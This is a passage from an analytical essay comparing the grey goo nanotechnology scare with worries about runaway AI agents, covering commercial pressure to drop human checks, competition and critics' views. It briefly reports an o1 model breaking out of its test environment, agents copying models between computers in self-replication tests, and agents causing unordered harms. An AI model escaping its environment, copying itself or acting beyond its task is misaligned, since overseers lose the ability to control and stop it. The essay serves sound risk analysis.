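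Drexler does not claim that independent agents are impossible or that nobody will build them. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he assumes, rather than disputes, the importance of concerns about agents. In a footnote to the 2025 essay, he lists ways in which AI might come to pursue or protect goals, including imitation, training by trial and error, and design choices. He calls economic pressure on AI and corporations "worse" and adds "beware!" This makes his case weaker than the one he and Phoenix made in 2004, when they argued that the alternative to free-range replicators would be better for manufacturers as well as safer. Drexler has made a good case that people could do without independent AI agents, but whether they would be better off commercially without them is much less clear.

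### What customers pay for

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern compares AI tools, which only advise people, with AI agents, which act. Gwern expects agents to be more intelligent and efficient, and worth more money, because they can try something, see what happens and improve the way they learn.

Supervision also takes time. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a person needs one minute for each check. The table shows how long the job takes if the AI spends ten seconds on each step and if a later model spends only one.

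| How often a person checks | AI takes 10 seconds a step | AI takes 1 second a step |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| Every tenth step | 27 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Every step | 117 minutes | 102 minutes |

Checking every tenth step makes the job take 1.6 times as long with the slower model and seven times as long with the faster one, so customers would have more reason to drop the checks as AI improved. This did not apply to replicators, because better nanotechnology would have made the fixed factory more attractive.

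Even an AI that only gives advice may lead its user to make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI itself is an exceptionally useful resource for anyone who asks it for the best plan, so the best plan may be one that the AI carries out. The user could forbid such plans, but would then have to accept a worse one.

In early 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 441* that he had set several research agents to work before a dawn hike. They read thousands of papers while he was out of reach, and he estimated that each report would have taken him about a week. He was already planning "lieutenant" agents that would hand out work while he slept. Clark is not neutral, since his company sells such systems, but he describes a service that many people would pay for.

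Palfrey's *Time* article *Agency in the Age of AI* (2026) treats OpenAI's acquisition of OpenClaw, a free agent that runs on a user's own computer, as a sign that people are quickly giving agents more access, in some cases to email and bank accounts. Palfrey lists deleted inboxes and outages at Amazon's cloud computing service among the unintended results. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, likewise says that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

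However, unattended work is only part of what a runaway system would need. The table compares the demand for each part in a free-range replicator and in an AI agent.

| What runaway would take | Demand for it in a replicator | Demand for it in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working unattended | None, since fixed machines work better | Strong |
| Getting its own resources | None, since purified chemicals are easier to use | Some, as when users hand over bank accounts |
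| Carrying its own plan | None, since a computer outside can hold it | Some, since memory of earlier work is useful |
| Having no stopping point | None | Little for most jobs |

The maker of a runaway replicator would have to add all four on purpose. An AI company can earn money from the first and has good reasons to build some of the second and third. Drexler agrees that lasting knowledge and skills will be valuable, but argues that a system can keep them without wanting to preserve itself.

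The open-ended goal has the fewest buyers, since Clark wanted reports rather than an agent that never stopped writing them. But some customers do have unlimited goals. The Liberati's *Tech and the future part two* (2026) quotes the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who joked that when Silicon Valley tries to imagine superintelligence, it comes up with "no-holds-barred capitalism". Chiang was making fun of the paperclip story, but a company that always seeks more profit is also the most likely buyer of an agent that never finishes. The company's owners would still want the agent to obey the law and stop when told, so they would have reason to limit it if they noticed what it was doing.

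### Whether long tasks require wanting

Nate Soares argues in a forum post, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, that building an AI for a limited task might still produce a determined agent. When he wrote it, AI was poor at long projects, such as large pieces of engineering, and showed little behaviour that looked like desire. He expected skill at long projects and desire-like behaviour to grow together, because a system that finishes a long project has to keep working towards the result when something gets in its way.

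One commenter replied that a person can plan the destruction of the world without wanting to do it. Another answered that the post's question was instead whether a system could do such work without wanting anything at all. Soares may be right that a long task requires persistence, but an agent that keeps going until it has written a report need not want anything afterwards, and resource runaway requires a goal that outlasts the task.

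The difference is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent can do harm even while working on a limited task. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test, though its task was small and had a clear end.

According to *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Drexler says little about some subjects, including when people would want agents. A less sympathetic reader complained that Drexler's recent writing is mostly "vague big metaphors" and does not explain how anything would work.

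### Competition

Competing companies and countries might adopt agents even if each would prefer that everyone use only supervised services. Drexler replies in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that AI could make the world so much richer that fighting for a larger share would not be worth the risk. He assumes logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of wealth adds the same utility.

Suppose two rivals each hold half of an economy that could grow a thousandfold. If they share the growth equally, each becomes 1,000 times richer. If one wins a race and takes 90 per cent of the larger economy, it becomes 1,800 times richer. Measured by the natural logarithms of these numbers, the benefit is 6.9 for sharing and 7.5 for winning, so winning adds less than a tenth. If losing means staying at today's level of wealth, a rival should refuse to race when its chance of losing is above about 8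 per cent.

The arithmetic is right, but Drexler notes that it applies to one large decision, not a series of small ones. Companies mostly compete in small steps, such as letting an agent run a little longer between checks. Each step brings an immediate gain and adds only a little risk, so a company that would never accept the total risk at once might still take it on gradually.

### Two readings of the precedent

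Some writers see runaway AI as another grey goo, a vivid story that becomes implausible when somebody asks how each step would work. Ball writes in *Techno-pipe dreams* that people in the late 1990s saw grey goo as they see "superintelligent AI" today, as the creation that might bring about our downfall. He asks readers not to let Silicon Valley trick them again.

Richard Jones, the physicist who thought Drexler's machines would lose out to living cells, sees the same continuity. In 2005 he attended a meeting in San Francisco where people expected Drexler's nanotechnology to bring abundance and an end to ageing. *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, reviews Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* and argues that similar beliefs now guide some of the richest people in the world. Jones also worries that extreme scenarios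 distract from the problems new technologies are already causing. Farrell (2025) reviewed the book under the title *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*.

Intermittent Conjecture's *Frankenstein and the Gray Goo* (2025) suggests that technical people find the idea of a machine that builds itself, or a program that writes better programs, so satisfying that they "brush aside the hidden assumptions". That is a fair criticism of the omnivorous replicators Drexler described in 1986, since he had no design for them.

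Closer study found that grey goo would spread more slowly than first thought, but did not show that it was physically impossible. People stopped worrying because nobody had such a machine or a reason to make one. Some of the assumptions about AI have experimental support, since agents have copied models from one computer to another in controlled tests. Nobody has tested the assumptions that an AI would have an open-ended goal and could run a whole industry without people.

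A rival explanation is that worry about grey goo faded because nobody built the technology. If so, that gives no comfort about AI, which companies are building. Josh Hall, a supporter of Drexler's nanotechnology, holds the first part of this view. According to Jones, Hall thinks the scientific establishment blocked the work, which might have succeeded with a billion dollars a year for ten years. Drexler also blames politics, and writes that "headwinds" led people to forget a favourable 2006 review of the physics.

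Nanotechnology in general was well funded. According to *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn*, the American government's programme has spent up to about $45 billion since 2001, more than four times the sum Hall had in mind. But most researchers used the word "nanotechnology" for other things. The essay estimates that investment in AI is at least ten times higher, mostly from private companies.

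Jones finds the political explanation unconvincing. In *The slow road to digital matter*, he points out that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is a good way to make a scientific career, and that American quarrels did not constrain researchers in China or Europe. He thinks Drexler's followers underestimated the practical difficulties and drew the wrong lessons from biology. In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted full molecular nanotechnology by around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029. Jones notes that Drexler's nanotechnology remains largely unrealised, while AI has undoubtedly made huge progress.

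Whether nanotechnology stalled for lack of money or because it was too hard, the comparison with AI fails, because AI has plenty of money and has so far proved easier. Neither explanation gives a reason to expect the worry about AI to fade as the worry about grey goo did, though this doesn't show that AI will run out of control.

Drexler (2024) argued in *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* that AI's success at designing proteins had opened a path to the molecular machines he had long wanted. Jones doubts that AI will help if the original designs misunderstood how matter behaves at that scale. If Drexler is right, AI could bring back the danger of grey goo, though somebody would still need a motive to build a replicator that could survive outdoors.

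### What calculation added

Freitas's paper improved the debate about grey goo because it gave people numbers to disagree about. Finney could accept the heat limit and still dispute the 100 megajoules per kilogram. Calculations about AI can do the same for physical questions. A critic of Binder's doubling times, for example, can dispute which machines would take longest to build. An estimate of how little computing power a botnet of household devices would have is a more useful starting point than a warning that AI could take over the internet.

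But no physical quantity limits how badly an AI's goals might turn out, or how long its owners might leave it unchecked. Estimates based on current models also go out of date quickly. Bacteria divide as fast now as they did in 2000, whereas the best success rate in Palisade Research's self-copying tests rose steeply in less than a year.

A calculation can also be correct but measure the wrong thing. McCluskey complained that Freitas estimated how long replicators would take to convert the biosphere, rather than how long they would take to kill it. Similarly, the time an automated industry would need to cover the Earth is only an upper limit on the time people would have to regain control of it, because they might lose the ability to stop it long before then.

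### Names and simplifications

Drexler came to regret the name "grey goo". He has since written more generally, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that complex ideas that spread casually "almost always round to false". They lose their qualifications and become cartoons that well-informed critics rightly reject, and people then forget the original idea.

The paperclip story has suffered similarly. The Liberati sets it beside *Frankenstein* and the multiplying brooms of the sorcerer's apprentice, as another version of the old tale about a creation that turns on its maker. The resemblance is real, but it has no bearing on whether a particular AI system would keep acquiring resources.

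Drexler's own title, "Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything", has the same fault. He admits in a footnote to the later essay that it "drops important qualifiers, of course". The essay itself is about what training produces by default, and it allows for several ways AI might come to pursue goals. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want*, cites Drexler to support the broader claim that no AI system built so far has drives like those of evolved creatures. Boudry adds that if nobody asks these systems anything, they will do nothing forever. That may be true, but an agent can now work through the night on a single request.

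Nanotechnology researchers wanted people to forget grey goo because it threatened their funding, whereas frightening stories about AI can help the companies that build it. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that these stories are better advertising than any a company could buy, since they leave the public marvelling at what the systems can do. Companies may therefore have less incentive to correct exaggerations. That is a reason to check each story against the original test, but it does not make the stories false.

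### Denial and alarm

After the grey goo scare, many nanotechnology scientists dismissed Drexler's ideas altogether. Jones disagrees with Drexler on many scientific points but thinks the American scientific establishment treated him unfairly.

Nanotechnology researchers could reject Drexler's vision because their own work did not depend on it. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* gives the examples of quantum dots in television screens and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines. Both succeeded without assemblers, and their makers could stop using the word "nanotechnology" when it became awkward. AI companies would find it harder to reject the idea of a machine that reasons and plans like a person, because it has been part of their field from the start and is also what they sell.

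Many of the warnings about AI have come from inside the industry. Clark reported in 2026 that about 1,337 employees, including senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had asked the American government to help them pace AI progress. Nanotechnology had no equivalent, since the researchers closest to Drexler's ideas mostly wanted to go faster.

Experts outside the AI laboratories have raised doubts like those raised about Drexler's ideas. Computational Complexity (2025), a computer science blog, argues that behaviour which looks goal-directed is a product of an AI's training and not evidence of independent agency. That is a reasonable caution against reading desires into software, but the danger does not depend on AI wanting anything. Software without desires can also spread out of control, as the Morris worm did in 1988.

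### Accident and misuse

In 2004 Drexler complained that fear of accidents had distracted attention from what people might deliberately do with nanotechnology. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, makes a similar complaint about AI. He thinks the main danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, which would make dangerous technologies easier to create. Many people find a rogue AI implausible, and he argues that they have mistakenly dismissed the whole danger as a result. Computational Complexity also expresses more concern about malicious use and misplaced trust than about hostile machines.

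Drexler now also warns of a kind of harm that requires neither an accident nor malice. Developers select AI systems that please people, and he fears that this could weaken human judgement and values. His example is social media, where programs that held people's attention also contributed to addiction and polarisation.

This lesson applies only partly to AI. A grey goo accident would have required a machine that nobody was building, so time spent worrying about it was largely wasted. AI agents have already caused harm that nobody ordered, including the break-ins of 2026. Misuse can also turn into an accident, because a criminal who tells agents to earn as much money as they can may be unable to stop them.

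Some safeguards against accidents leave the danger of deliberate harm in place or make it worse. The nanofactory removed the risk of an accident but would have made weapons cheaper. Nielsen argues that much of the work on AI alignment, the effort to make systems do what people intend, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. An AI that reliably obeyed its owner would be less likely to get out of control, but more useful to an owner who wanted to do harm.
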